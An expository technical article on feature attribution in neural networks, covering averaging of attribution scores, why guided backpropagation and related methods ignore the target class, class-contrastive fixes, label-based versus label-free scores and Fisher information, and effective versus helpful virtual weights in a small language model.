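They chose the root mean square as the simplest average that prevents positive and negative attributions from cancelling. They used the graph only in ways that require the strength of connections, not their sign. They deleted the weakest connections to see how many the network needs, and searched for *modules*, groups of features with strong connections among themselves and weaker ones to the rest. The search uses the logarithm of $E_{ij}$, so $E_{ij}$ can't be negative. For transformers, however, they summed feature $j$'s signed effects across all token positions before squaring, so opposite effects from two positions in the same text still cancel.

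In the post explaining this choice, Apollo Research reports that it first tried to attribute a measure of the target's overall size, but that contributions could still cancel. One such measure is the target's mean square. In a linear network, integrated gradients would then score each source by the mean of its contribution times the target's value, which gives 6 for P, −2 for Q and 1 for M. These scores add up to 5, the target's mean square, so completeness holds. M's positive score also reflects that it facilitates on the inputs where the target is large, which can't be seen from the sign-normalised mean. But a source with contributions of 1, 3, 0 and 0 would score zero, because $1 \times 3$ and $3 \times (-1)$ cancel. The root mean square avoids this, and Apollo Research reports that it found no case where this measure missed an obviously important connection, provided the features are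 well chosen.

A reader of the post questioned averaging, arguing that some phenomena occur only in particular cases. A tool that explains individual inputs might therefore be more useful, both for finding general patterns and for noticing exceptions. One author replied that a single input can't reveal the network's features, because the only relevant direction in a layer would be the direction of its activations on that input, and every input would seem to have its own feature. It takes several inputs to show which directions the network reuses. The author granted that averaging loses information about what an interaction does, but not necessarily about its strength, as long as the threshold for keeping a connection is low enough to include those that matter on only a handful of inputs.

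A low threshold keeps rare, strong connections, but it also keeps weak, constant ones. If a connection contributes 10 on one input in 10,000 and nothing on the rest, its root mean square is 0.1, the same as that of a connection that contributes 0.1 on every input. A threshold below 0.1 keeps both, and the graph doesn't show which is which. The scores for individual inputs would distinguish them.

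### What can be computed from what

The most informative record is the raw signed score of every source for every output on every input, but it is often too large to keep. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 signed scores per source for each prediction, so in practice people choose a target or a summary first. The order of the steps then matters. For example, one can normalise the scores by the target's sign and then average them, but can't recover that result from the raw mean alone unless the target had the same sign on every input.

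| From | To | What else is necessary | Can the step be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signed score for one target | Sign-normalised score | The sign of the target's value | Yes, with the same sign, unless the target is zero |
| Raw signed scores for two logits | Score for the logit difference | Nothing | No, because equal contributions to both logits disappear |
| Raw signed scores for all outputs | Norm over outputs | Nothing | No, because the signs and the division among outputs disappear |
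| Raw signed scores for all logits | KL divergence | The output probabilities, and a removal that subtracts exactly these scores | No |
| Change in every class's log-probability | KL divergence | The output probabilities | No |
| Norm over outputs | KL divergence | Not possible: $u$ and $v$ have the same norm | |
| KL divergence | Which class gained | Not possible: opposite changes can have the same divergence | |
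| Attention weights | Attention rollout | Nothing | No, because many sets of weights give the same product |
| ALTI's shares | ALTI-Logit | The signed updates to the chosen logit at every layer and position | No, because the scores are sums over layers and positions |
| Rollout, ALTI or Eigen-CAM alone | A signed score for an output | Not possible: none of them uses the final classification step | |
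| Raw signed scores on each input | Raw mean, sign-normalised mean or root mean square | The target's signs, for the sign-normalised mean | No |
| Any one of these three averages | Either of the others | Not possible in general: P, Q and M have the same raw mean, and Q and M the same root mean square | |

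## Do methods that are given a target respond to it?

A target-agnostic method returns one map per input because it doesn't take a target output. Some other methods take a target class but return nearly the same map for every class. These target-insensitive methods are easier to misread, since a heatmap titled "cat" looks like an explanation of the cat logit.

### How researchers noticed

Two early methods, Deconvnet and guided backpropagation, both from 2014, send a signal from the chosen logit back to the pixels. The ordinary gradient stops at every ReLU that was inactive when the network processed the image. Deconvnet instead stops the signal at every ReLU where the signal is negative, and guided backpropagation stops it in either case. Guided backpropagation in particular produces crisp outlines of objects.

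*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier doubts about the pictures from guided backpropagation and Deconvnet. Mahendran and Vedaldi observed in 2016 that the pictures stay almost the same when the user picks another class. In 2018, Nie, Zhang and Patel offered the theoretical explanation that both methods partly reconstruct the input image, regardless of the network's output. The outlines from guided backpropagation depend heavily on the local connections of convolutional networks, while those from Deconvnet depend on max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region.

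The same year, Adebayo and colleagues designed two *sanity checks* to test this suspicion. Gupta and Arora (2019) describe both in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer. The other retrains the network on shuffled labels, so that it can't learn any real connection between images and classes. A method fails if its maps look much the same afterwards.

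When a network's weights are randomised, an attribution map can look unchanged for a trivial reason. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel by its gradient, so even if random weights make the gradient random, the product still looks like the image, though the scores may have changed completely. The problem is more serious for guided backpropagation. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that its maps stay identical when only the last layer is randomised. That layer determines which class the network predicts, so a map that doesn't depend on it can't explain the classification.

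### Why the maps converge

Sixt and colleagues showed that several other methods fail too, and for many of them they could prove why. Their main case is the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$, which passes relevance back only along positive contributions. For each layer $l$, let $Z_l$ be the matrix whose columns hold the fractions of each neuron's relevance that go to the neurons of the layer before. The map is then a product:

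$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v_c$$

The vector $v_c$ contains the logit of the chosen class and zeros elsewhere. It is the rightmost factor in the product and the only one that depends on the choice of class. The entries of every $Z_l$ are nonnegative, and each column normally sums to 1.

Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first sends 0.8 of its relevance to the first neuron of the previous layer and 0.2 to the second. The second sends them 0.4 and 0.6. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and class B with all its relevance on the second. One layer back, the split is (0.8, 0.2) for A and (0.4, 0.6) for B. Two layers back, it is (0.72, 0.28) for A and (0.56, 0.44) for B. Ten layers back, the first neuron holds 0.6667 of A's relevance and 0.6666 of B's, so the two maps are practically the same.

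To see what drives this, write the two columns as $(a, 1-a)$ and $(b, 1-b)$. If the first neuron holds a fraction $u$ of the relevance, then one layer further back it holds

$$au + b(1-u) = b + (a-b)\,u$$

Each layer therefore multiplies the gap between the classes by $a - b$, which is 0.4 in the example. Without negative entries, $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't grow, and it shrinks unless the two neurons send their relevance to entirely different neurons. With negative entries, the gap can grow. If $a = 1.5$ and $b = -0.5$, the columns still sum to 1, but the gap doubles at every layer.

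Sixt and colleagues prove the general version. Under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of *rank one*, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector. Such a matrix can be written as $c\,\gamma^T$, and multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives

$$(c\,\gamma^T)\,v = (\gamma^T v)\, c$$

Here $\gamma^T v$ is a single number, so the later layers can change the strength and sign of the map but not its pattern $c$, which comes from the layers near the input. Heatmap software usually removes the strength by rescaling. Target-sign normalisation would also remove the sign, so the map would no longer depend on the target.

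In simulations, convergence was exponentially fast. Real convolutional layers can slow it because each neuron connects to only a small part of the image. If the layers never mix neighbouring positions, the pattern converges separately at each position, and the choice of class can still brighten one part of the map and dim another.

### Which methods are affected

The proof covers only methods with non-negative matrices. For the other methods, Sixt and colleagues relied on experiments or on the earlier analysis by Nie and colleagues.

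| Method | Does the map's pattern depend on the later layers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation | Hardly | All matrices are non-negative |
| Alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | Hardly, in tests | Its negative entries don't prevent convergence |
| PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate the signal in each neuron's input | Hardly, in tests | One direction dominates the matrices |
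| Guided backpropagation, Deconvnet, RectGrad | Hardly | They cut off negative or weak backward signals |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Positive and negative relevance mix |
| Gradients, gradient times input, basic LRP, integrated gradients | Yes | They keep the gradient's signs |
| Methods that only alter the input and observe the output | Yes | They don't pass relevance backward |

One experiment used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on 200 ImageNet photographs. The similarity was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

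Another experiment replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, passed both back to the input, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when they have the same pattern. Over 1,000 runs per network, every modified rule except basic LRP and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99. Even in a six-layer network, the median for the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$ exceeded 0.999999.

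DeepLIFT also separates positive and negative contributions, but when relevance passes through a negative weight, DeepLIFT moves it from one group to the other. Sixt and colleagues built a version without this exchange, and it converged like the other methods. So separating the two groups does no harm as long as relevance can still move between them during the backward pass.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) disputes this diagnosis, arguing that these maps represent the input information the network uses in its decision rather than scores of the inputs. That would help explain the outlines, but a user who asked about one class would still get a map that hardly depends on that class.

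### Why good-looking maps hid the problem

Sixt and colleagues suggest that the failure went unnoticed partly because the standard image datasets show one kind of object per picture. On such pictures, a method that outlines whatever object is present will outline the right one, even if it ignores the target.

Results from Deng and colleagues support this. They selected as many of the highest-scoring pixels as there were pixels in the labelled box around the object, then measured the share that fell inside the box. On the network VGG19, the share was 39.8% for guided backpropagation, which ignores the class, compared with 34.5% for plain gradients and 30.7% for LRP with the epsilon rule, both of which respond to the class.

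Deng and colleagues tested the response directly. For each of 1,000 photographs, they computed maps for the same two classes and measured the Euclidean distance between the two maps. The distances were large for gradients, LRP and their own method, which learns to reconstruct each layer from the one above. They were small for Deconvnet and guided backpropagation.

Deep Taylor decomposition also scored fairly high, but the score was misleading. Its two maps were the same on some images, while on others one class had a negative logit and a map that was zero everywhere, which produced a large distance from the other map. Interpreting a distance therefore requires looking at the individual maps. Even maps that differ between classes may be wrong, since a method that returned fresh random noise for each class would score very high on this test.

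*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) used a test that depends less on scale. For each image, it measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the maps for the most probable and second most probable classes. A method passed on a given network if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. This is a lenient standard, since two random selections would share only about 5%.

Grad-CAM does not suffer from rank-one convergence but still failed on three of the four networks, so avoiding that problem doesn't guarantee a useful response to the target. On DenseNet, it passed at the final convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class, but failed at the normalisation layer that follows, where nearly all channels were active. Williamson and colleagues infer that maps separate classes better when each class activates its own small set of channels.

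However, the runner-up class is often closely related to the top class. The examples include a green lizard and an American chameleon, for which a large overlap may be correct.

### Image grids

The *grid pointing game* tests attribution methods on images that contain clearly different classes. The tester joins four photographs, each of a different class, into a 2 × 2 grid, picks one of the classes and measures what share of the positive attribution falls in its quadrant. A map that didn't depend on the chosen class would average 25%.

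Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. At the pixel level, gradient times input and integrated gradients did badly, as their positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the right quadrant as inside. The same methods did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the last convolutional layer, and Grad-CAM is normally used only there. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage came from explaining a smaller part of the network.

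LRP did best overall, even though it used the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, probably because Rao and colleagues used the epsilon rule in the layers after those. Sixt and colleagues had studied a similar mixture on VGG-16 and found that the last layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map but couldn't change the details within them. Changing whole regions can improve the grid test score, which depends only on which quadrant the attribution falls in.

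A correct method can still score low in the grid test. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the fur in one quadrant may raise the logit of the other breed, and a faithful map should then mark both dogs. Rao and colleagues therefore designed a stricter setting, *DiFull*, in which each quadrant passes through the network separately and has its own classifier. The other three quadrants can't influence the chosen logit, so any attribution to them must be an error. The bottom-right quadrant contains the same class as the top-left, to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class.

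Grad-CAM failed in this way because it weights each channel by the gradient averaged over all positions, which discards the gradient's location. Suppose a channel has activation 5 in the two quadrants that contain the repeated class and 0 in the other two, and the gradient is 4 in the top-left quadrant, which contains one of the copies, and 0 elsewhere. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both copies a score of 5. Multiplying gradient and activation at each position would give the top-left copy 20 and the other copy 0.

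Methods that send a signal back through the network, including guided backpropagation, did almost perfectly on DiFull because nothing can flow back through a missing connection. DiFull detects attribution to places that can't matter, but it doesn't test whether the map inside the connected quadrant would change for a different class. That requires comparing two classes on the same classifier.

### Making classes compete

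Several remedies compute attributions for more than one class and compare them. In the example below, a photograph shows a cat on a road, and four sources contribute to three logits.

| Source | Cat | Dog | Truck | Cat minus dog | Cat minus weighted others | Competition, for cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Slit pupils | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Collar | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0.2 | 0 |
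| Road | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | −5.8 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 2.3 | 9 |

*Contrastive LRP*, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2018, makes one map for the chosen class and another for all other classes together. It scales both to the same total, subtracts the second from the first and sets negative results to zero. Sixt and colleagues object that this doesn't fix convergence. If both maps have the same pattern, subtraction removes nearly everything, and the software then rescales the faint remainder into a heatmap.

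Treating all the other classes as one group also ignores how probable each one is. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) instead starts LRP from the gradient of the chosen class's probability. The starting value is $p_t(1 - p_t)$ for the chosen class and $-p_t\,p_s$ for another class $s$, where $p_t$ and $p_s$ are their probabilities. The class of a second object in the picture has a higher probability than an absent class, so the method subtracts more relevance for it.

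A later method, "Why Not Other Classes?", subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' maps. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) gives the weights as a softmax over the logits without the chosen class:

$$\alpha_s = \frac{e^{S_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{S_k}}$$

Since $p_s = (1 - p_t)\,\alpha_s$, the two methods weight the classes in the same proportions and differ only by the factor $p_t(1 - p_t)$. In the example, the weights are 0.27 for "dog" and 0.73 for "truck", which gives the scores under "Cat minus weighted others" in the table.

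Gupta and Arora compute gradient times input for every class and compare each pixel's scores without subtracting them. A positive score for the chosen class stays only if no other class gives the pixel a higher one, and a negative score stays only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other pixels get zero. The scores are roughly comparable across classes because, by completeness, each class's scores add up to its logit, at least in ReLU networks without biases. In the table, the collar gets zero because it supports "dog" more strongly. The fur keeps its full score of 4 because it ties, but it would get zero if its score for "dog" were 4.1.

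With this change, gradient times input passes the sanity checks, but partly for an arithmetic reason. On a network with random weights and 1,000 classes, the chosen class has the highest or lowest score for only one or two pixels in every thousand. The map is therefore nearly blank, as Gupta and Arora found on VGG-19, and looks nothing like the original. The map would have changed even if the scores for the trained network had been poor, so passing doesn't show that those scores are good.

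*Hidden in Plain Sight*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports the broadest results. Comparing attributions across classes improved 18 methods on 7 network designs by up to a factor of two, in tests that included image grids and randomised weights.

An earlier version explains one way to do it. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, apply a softmax to the scaled scores $H$ of each pixel across a set of classes $K$:

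$$M_c = \frac{e^{H_c / 0.1}}{\sum_{k \in K} e^{H_k / 0.1}}$$

The final score is $H_c M_c$ if $M_c$ is more than 0.01 above $1/|K|$, its value when all classes have equal scores. Otherwise, the final score is zero. Dividing the class scores by 0.1 enlarges small differences, so scores of 0.8 and 0.7 for two classes become 73% and 27%.

In a grid test on ResNet-50, the share of attribution in the right quadrant rose from 0.42 to 0.58 for integrated gradients, from 0.72 to 0.91 for Grad-CAM and from 0.35 to 0.89 for guided backpropagation. The last increase is surprising because guided backpropagation is known to ignore the class. If its maps had been exactly equal across classes, every $M_c$ would have been $1/|K|$ and the result blank, so the maps must have contained small differences that the softmax could amplify.

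These gains arose partly because $K$ consisted of the four classes in the grid, which gave the method the rival classes, information the standard methods lacked. On ordinary photographs with several objects, the average gain in the same measure was only 0.04. Walter and colleagues also revealed the highest-scoring pixels first and tracked how quickly the network recovered its prediction. On ResNet-50 the scores rose by only 0.01 or 0.02. On a vision transformer they fell for several methods, from 0.54 to 0.51 for Grad-CAM, so better localisation did not mean finding the pixels that the transformer needed.

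### When shared evidence matters

In the cat example, the fur contributes 4 to both "cat" and "dog", so it disappears from the difference. This is correct if the question is why the network predicted "cat" rather than "dog". But the fur is also the reason the network didn't predict "truck". Without it, "truck" would have the highest logit, and the probability of "cat" would fall from 0.84 to 0.12. An explanation of what the classification depended on therefore needs to include the fur, which subtraction removes.

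Williamson and colleagues ran into this trade-off. Their remedy removes the part of the chosen class's gradient that points in the same direction as the average gradient of the classes it is most often confused with. The resulting maps passed the overlap test on all four networks. But on VGG, erasing the pixels they ranked highest lowered the network's confidence by an average of 0.132, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that had failed the overlap test. Features that distinguish a class from similar classes can affect the network's confidence less than features they share.

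Walter and colleagues say that their softmax, unlike subtraction, keeps shared features, but this depends on which classes are compared. If the fur has a scaled score of 0.8 for "cat" and "dog" and 0 for "truck", comparing all three classes gives "cat" a share of about one half. This is more than the one third that equal scores would give, so the fur stays. If only "cat" and "dog" are compared, the share is exactly what equal scores would give, so the fur disappears, as it does under subtraction.

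### When similar maps are correct

Two classes can depend on the same features. If one logit is $3x_1 + x_2$ and another is $6x_1 + 2x_2$, the correct attributions have the same pattern for both. A large overlap between a method's maps for two kinds of lizard is therefore weak evidence against the method.

This defence doesn't work for the methods that converge. Sixt and colleagues started from random relevance vectors, which draw on the last layers in many different proportions, and the maps still had the same pattern. It is very unlikely that nearly all of those combinations depend on the pixels in the same way.

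Removing a feature and measuring the change in both logits shows whether its scores for two classes should differ. Removing the fur lowers "cat" and "dog" by 4 each, so equal scores are right. Removing the slit pupils lowers "cat" by 5 and leaves "dog" unchanged, so a method that gives the pupils the same score for both classes is wrong about at least one of them. Walter and colleagues ran a similar test on a photograph of a cougar and found that erasing just an ear made the network much less certain.

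Erasing part of a photograph can also disrupt a network's prediction because the result looks unnatural. A cleaner test adds known evidence before training. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reassigned the labels of a set of images and then added a mark, such as a watermark, to the images of one class only. A network that reached over 95% accuracy on them had to be using the mark, so nearly all the attribution should fall on it. Adding a different mark for each class would test whether a method responds to its target, because the tester would know which mark belonged to which logit.

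Maps that differ between classes need the same scrutiny. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) describes classifiers that had to separate cats from another class and relied mainly on the features of one class. The maps for the other class still highlighted the object and scored well for localisation, but removing the highlighted pixels didn't affect the prediction as expected from the maps.

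## Can a network use the label outside training?

People usually explain the output for the correct class. One objection is that the network doesn't receive that class when it processes a photograph, so a score that depends on it seems to describe something the network could not have responded to.

### The argument from access

During training, the label affects the weights through the loss. After training, the network computes its logits from the pixels and the weights alone. Suppose it gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox". If an annotator changes the label from "cat" to "dog", all the activations and probabilities stay the same.

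If neurons are scored by whether they reduce the loss, a neuron that raises the dog logit gets a positive score when the label is "dog" and a negative score when the label is "cat". The network is the same in both cases, so the sign describes a comparison that an observer makes between the network's output and the label.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't make such comparisons useless. One gear can make a clock run five minutes fast, even though no part of the clock responds to the correct time. The argument also doesn't apply to many signed attributions, because their target isn't the label.

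### Replies about the chosen output

The network computes the dog logit, and the neuron raises it, whatever label the annotator wrote. The choice to explain the dog logit instead of the cat logit comes from outside the network, but it only selects one of the network's outputs. If users look up the label first, it determines which map they see without changing what any map contains.

A network can also use its own prediction of the label. *GAUGE* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built to do this. The classifier combines several kinds of data, such as heart scans and medical records. A separate model fills in missing data, and its reconstructions are sometimes misleading. The classifier makes a provisional prediction, then scores each piece of data, such as an image patch or an entry in the record, by computing gradient times input for the predicted class's logit. In a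 second pass, it reduces its attention to the pieces with low scores.

This scoring doesn't use the label. With the most data missing, the method averaged 85.6 on six benchmarks (accuracy on four and a related measure on two), compared with 84.3 when random numbers replaced the scores. Shi and colleagues add up absolute values to avoid cancellation, so a score reflects how strongly a piece affects the predicted class, not whether it supports that class. A network can therefore use its provisional prediction as a target, but the prediction can't replace the label, because when it is wrong the classifier favours the pieces that most affected the wrong class.

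### Replies about the label

A network can receive labels as part of its input. A user might show a language model ten film reviews with their sentiments and ask for the sentiment of an eleventh. The ten labels are then ordinary tokens in the prompt, so changing one can change the activations, and an attribution method can score each as a source. The eleventh label, which determines whether the answer is correct, is absent unless the prompt includes it, as when AtMan appended the answer to the prompt to trace attention back from it.

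A language model reading a text receives each label as input one step after it has to predict it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives an example in which a small model reads the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" as several tokens, ending with "IN" and "E". At "IN", the label is "E", the token the model has to predict. One step later, "E" is the input, and the model could compare it with its prediction. However, each position in this model can read only itself and earlier positions, so the activations at "IN" can't respond to "E". When a model generates its own text, the next input is the token it has just chosen, which is a guess rather than a label.

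Some systems keep learning after deployment. If a spam filter updates its weights whenever a user corrects it, the label arrives too late to affect how the filter treats that message, but it affects how the filter treats later ones. A system can also learn at test time from a loss that needs no label, such as one that rewards confident predictions. In that case, only the system's own predictions change the weights.

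A network can use a label outside training only if the label reaches it before the computation in question, either as input or through an earlier change to the weights. A loss-based score for a prediction normally uses a label that reaches the network afterwards or never, so the argument from access holds for those scores.

### Averaging over labels

Without the label, one could try every possible label and average the scores. If the average weights each label by the probability the network gives it, the positive and negative scores cancel exactly.

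The usual loss for a classifier is the *cross-entropy*, $\ell = -\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the label. Because $\ln p_y = S_y - \ln \sum_k e^{S_k}$, its gradient with respect to the logit of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial S_c} = p_c - \mathbf{1}[c = y]$$

The last term is 1 for the label's class and 0 for every other. The gradients for the photograph with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are as follows.

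| Label | Probability of this label | Cat logit | Dog logit | Fox logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Fox | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative number means that raising the logit would reduce the loss. For the cat logit, the weighted average is $0.7 \times (-0.3) + 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0$. The average is zero for every logit because the average of $\mathbf{1}[c = y]$ is $p_c$, which makes the average gradient $p_c - p_c = 0$. Each row also sums to zero, so adding the same function to every logit leaves the gradient of the loss unchanged, as Srinivas and Fleuret point out.

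The squares don't cancel. Write $p$ for the list of probabilities and $e_y$ for a list with 1 at the label and 0 elsewhere. The average product of every pair of entries in the gradient is then

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[(p - e_y)(p - e_y)^T\big] = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.21 & -0.14 & -0.07 \\ -0.14 & 0.16 & -0.02 \\ -0.07 & -0.02 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let $\delta_c$ again be a source's contribution to the logit of class $c$, and let $\bar\delta$ be the average contribution, weighted by the class probabilities. To a first approximation, the source changes the log-probability of label $y$ by $\delta_y - \bar\delta$. A source that adds 1 to the dog logit and nothing to the others has $\bar\delta = 0.2$, so it changes the log-probability by about +0.8 if the label is "dog" and −0.2 if it is "cat" or "fox". Weighted by the class probabilities, these changes average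 $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times (-0.2) = 0$, and their squares average $0.2 \times 0.64 + 0.8 \times 0.04 = 0.16$, which is the dog entry on the diagonal of $F$. A source that subtracts 1 from the dog logit has the same average square, so the average square does not show the direction of the effect.

In general, the average square is $\delta^T F\,\delta$, the variance of the contributions. Half of this variance is the approximation to the KL divergence from the discussion of target-agnostic methods. The connection with the loss is exact if one removes the source instead of using gradients. Removal changes the probabilities from $p$ to $q$ and raises the loss by $\ln(p_y / q_y)$, and the average of this over labels drawn from $p$ is

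$$\sum_y p_y \ln \frac{p_y}{q_y} = D(p \,\|\, q)$$

For the source that adds 1 to the dog logit, the divergence is 0.065, and the approximation gives 0.08. Since the divergence can't be negative, removing a source never reduces the loss on average when the labels come from the network's own predictions. A source can only count as harmful if the labels come from somewhere else.

The result depends on drawing the labels from $p$. If 60% of similar photographs show cats, 30% dogs and 10% foxes, the average gradient over the real labels is $(0.7 - 0.6,\ 0.2 - 0.3,\ 0.1 - 0.1)$, or $(0.1, -0.1, 0)$, so the network overestimates cats and underestimates dogs. Choosing an output also keeps the sign and needs no label, since the source raises the dog logit in every case.

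### True and empirical Fisher information

The matrix $F$ is the *Fisher information* of the logits, which measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the logits change slightly. The same idea applies to the network's weights. If $J_n$ holds the rate at which each logit changes with each weight on training example $n$, the Fisher information of the weights is

$$F_\theta = \sum_n J_n^T \big(\mathrm{diag}(p_n) - p_n p_n^T\big) J_n$$

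Researchers use the Fisher information matrix to adjust training steps to the curvature of the loss and to judge which weights matter. Many use the training labels instead of averaging over the network's own predictions, which gives the *empirical Fisher*. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the name is misleading. The training labels are not samples from the network's predictions, so the empirical Fisher does not estimate the true Fisher.

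In the photograph example, the true value for the dog logit is 0.16, while the squared gradient for a single label is 0.64 if the label is "dog" and 0.04 otherwise. Squaring removes the sign but not the dependence on the label. An importance score based on squared loss gradients therefore partly measures how improbable the label was under the network's prediction.

The empirical and true Fisher matrices agree if the network reproduces the true probabilities and there is enough data for its size. Kunstner and colleagues consider both unlikely for large networks, which can fit their training labels almost perfectly. When they do, the gradients and the empirical Fisher are close to zero, even though the loss generally still has curvature. In least-squares regression, each example's term in the empirical Fisher is its term in the true Fisher multiplied by the squared error, so an error of 0.1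 shrinks the term to 1% of its true size.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the two matrices agree, either. In one demonstration with simple classifiers, they matched for a model with 73% accuracy whose assumptions about the data were correct, but differed for models with at least 85% accuracy whose assumptions were wrong. On a regression problem about house prices, training steps based on the two matrices pointed in almost opposite directions.

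Instead of using the training label, one can draw a label at random from the network's prediction and square the gradient for that label, which takes no more computation. For the dog logit, this gives 0.64 with probability 0.2 and 0.04 with probability 0.8, which averages to the correct 0.16. Kunstner and colleagues credit this observation to Martens and Grosse and recommend the true Fisher as a measure of curvature in almost all cases. They grant that the empirical Fisher has other useful information about how much the gradients vary between training examples, which may explain why training methods based on it often work well.

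### Effective and helpful weights

Turner and colleagues at Anthropic applied both a label-free and a label-based score to a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied the model's matrices together to obtain 331 million *virtual weights*, each describing a direct effect of one unit on another. The units are tokens, positions in the text, logits, and learned features that stand in for the neurons of the fully connected layer.

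Thousands of these units communicate through only 256 dimensions, so some virtual weights are by-products of the compression. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an *interference weight* if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. To find such weights, they measured two properties:

- *Effectiveness* is half the variance of the weight's contributions to the logits, averaged over a large amount of text. This is the approximate KL divergence derived above, and it uses no labels.
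- *Helpfulness* is the average increase in the loss when one removes the weight. The label is the token that actually comes next, so helpfulness can be positive or negative.

For a weight that adds $\delta$ to the logit of a single token $j$, removal changes the loss by

$$\Delta \ell = \ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-\delta})\big) + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[j = y]$$

Suppose the weight adds 1 to the logit of a token that has a probability of 1%. If that token doesn't come next, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.006. If it does come next, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.994. The weight therefore lowers the average loss if the token comes next more than about 0.6% of the time. Whether it does depends on the text and can't be determined from the model.

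In the "ACETYLCHOLINE" example, the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the logits raises the logit for "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight is harmful whenever it has an effect. It usually has very little effect, because other parts of the model lower the logit for "utions". It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E", the correct continuation, second.

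Effectiveness can also reveal inhibition. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, although its largest positive weights come from positions in the text and its weight from the line-break token is small. Its most effective weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Line breaks and other whitespace receive similar input through attention, and the negative weights stop the feature from activating on the other whitespace. Gradients would not show this inhibition, because they are zero when the feature is inactive. Turner and colleagues therefore computed what the feature's activation would be without each weight.

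Across the model, the most effective weights were all helpful. In every family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, effectiveness alone couldn't separate the helpful from the harmful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Many others were harmful, but their combined harm was about 8% of the combined help.

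Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. A model that kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, performed much worse. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better ranking would not improve the result much, because so many weights are helpful. In the random sample, the top 2.4% of weights accounted for 90% of the total help, and the top 13.6% accounted for 99%.

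Helpfulness takes much more computation to measure than effectiveness. A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so its average helpfulness is close to zero and takes a lot of text to estimate accurately. The team could compute effectiveness for all 331 million weights in one pass over 537 million tokens. For helpfulness, they measured only samples of weights, using a billion tokens for each estimate. They say that neither measure scales well to the largest models, except possibly for effects on the logits.

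The averaging argument explains why the two measures agree on the top-ranked weights. If the model's probabilities matched the real next-token frequencies in every context, each weight's helpfulness would equal an average KL divergence, and no weight could be harmful. Harmful weights therefore indicate that the model's predictions are wrong somewhere, which no label-free score can detect. Whether a weight is harmful also depends on the text. The same weight would be helpful in a text where "utions" often followed "IN".

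### Label leakage

The person who makes an explanation can also introduce the label, by choosing to explain the correct class. Jethani and colleagues studied what happens when readers see only the highest-scoring parts of an input, as a clinician might with no time to read all of a patient's notes. When the explanation is for the correct class, these parts can predict the label better than the whole input does, which they call *label leakage*.

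The proof uses two features. The first, $x_1$, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second, $x_2$, is always one half. The label is 1 with probability $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose $x_1$ is 0.2, so the label is 1 with probability 0.35. If the label is 1, the explanation shows only $x_2$, which is the same in every case, so a reader would estimate the probability of a 1 at 0.5. If the label is 0, the explanation shows $x_1$, and the reader would correctly estimate the probability of a 0 at 0.65. The explanation therefore sometimes makes the true label look more likely than it should, but never less likely.

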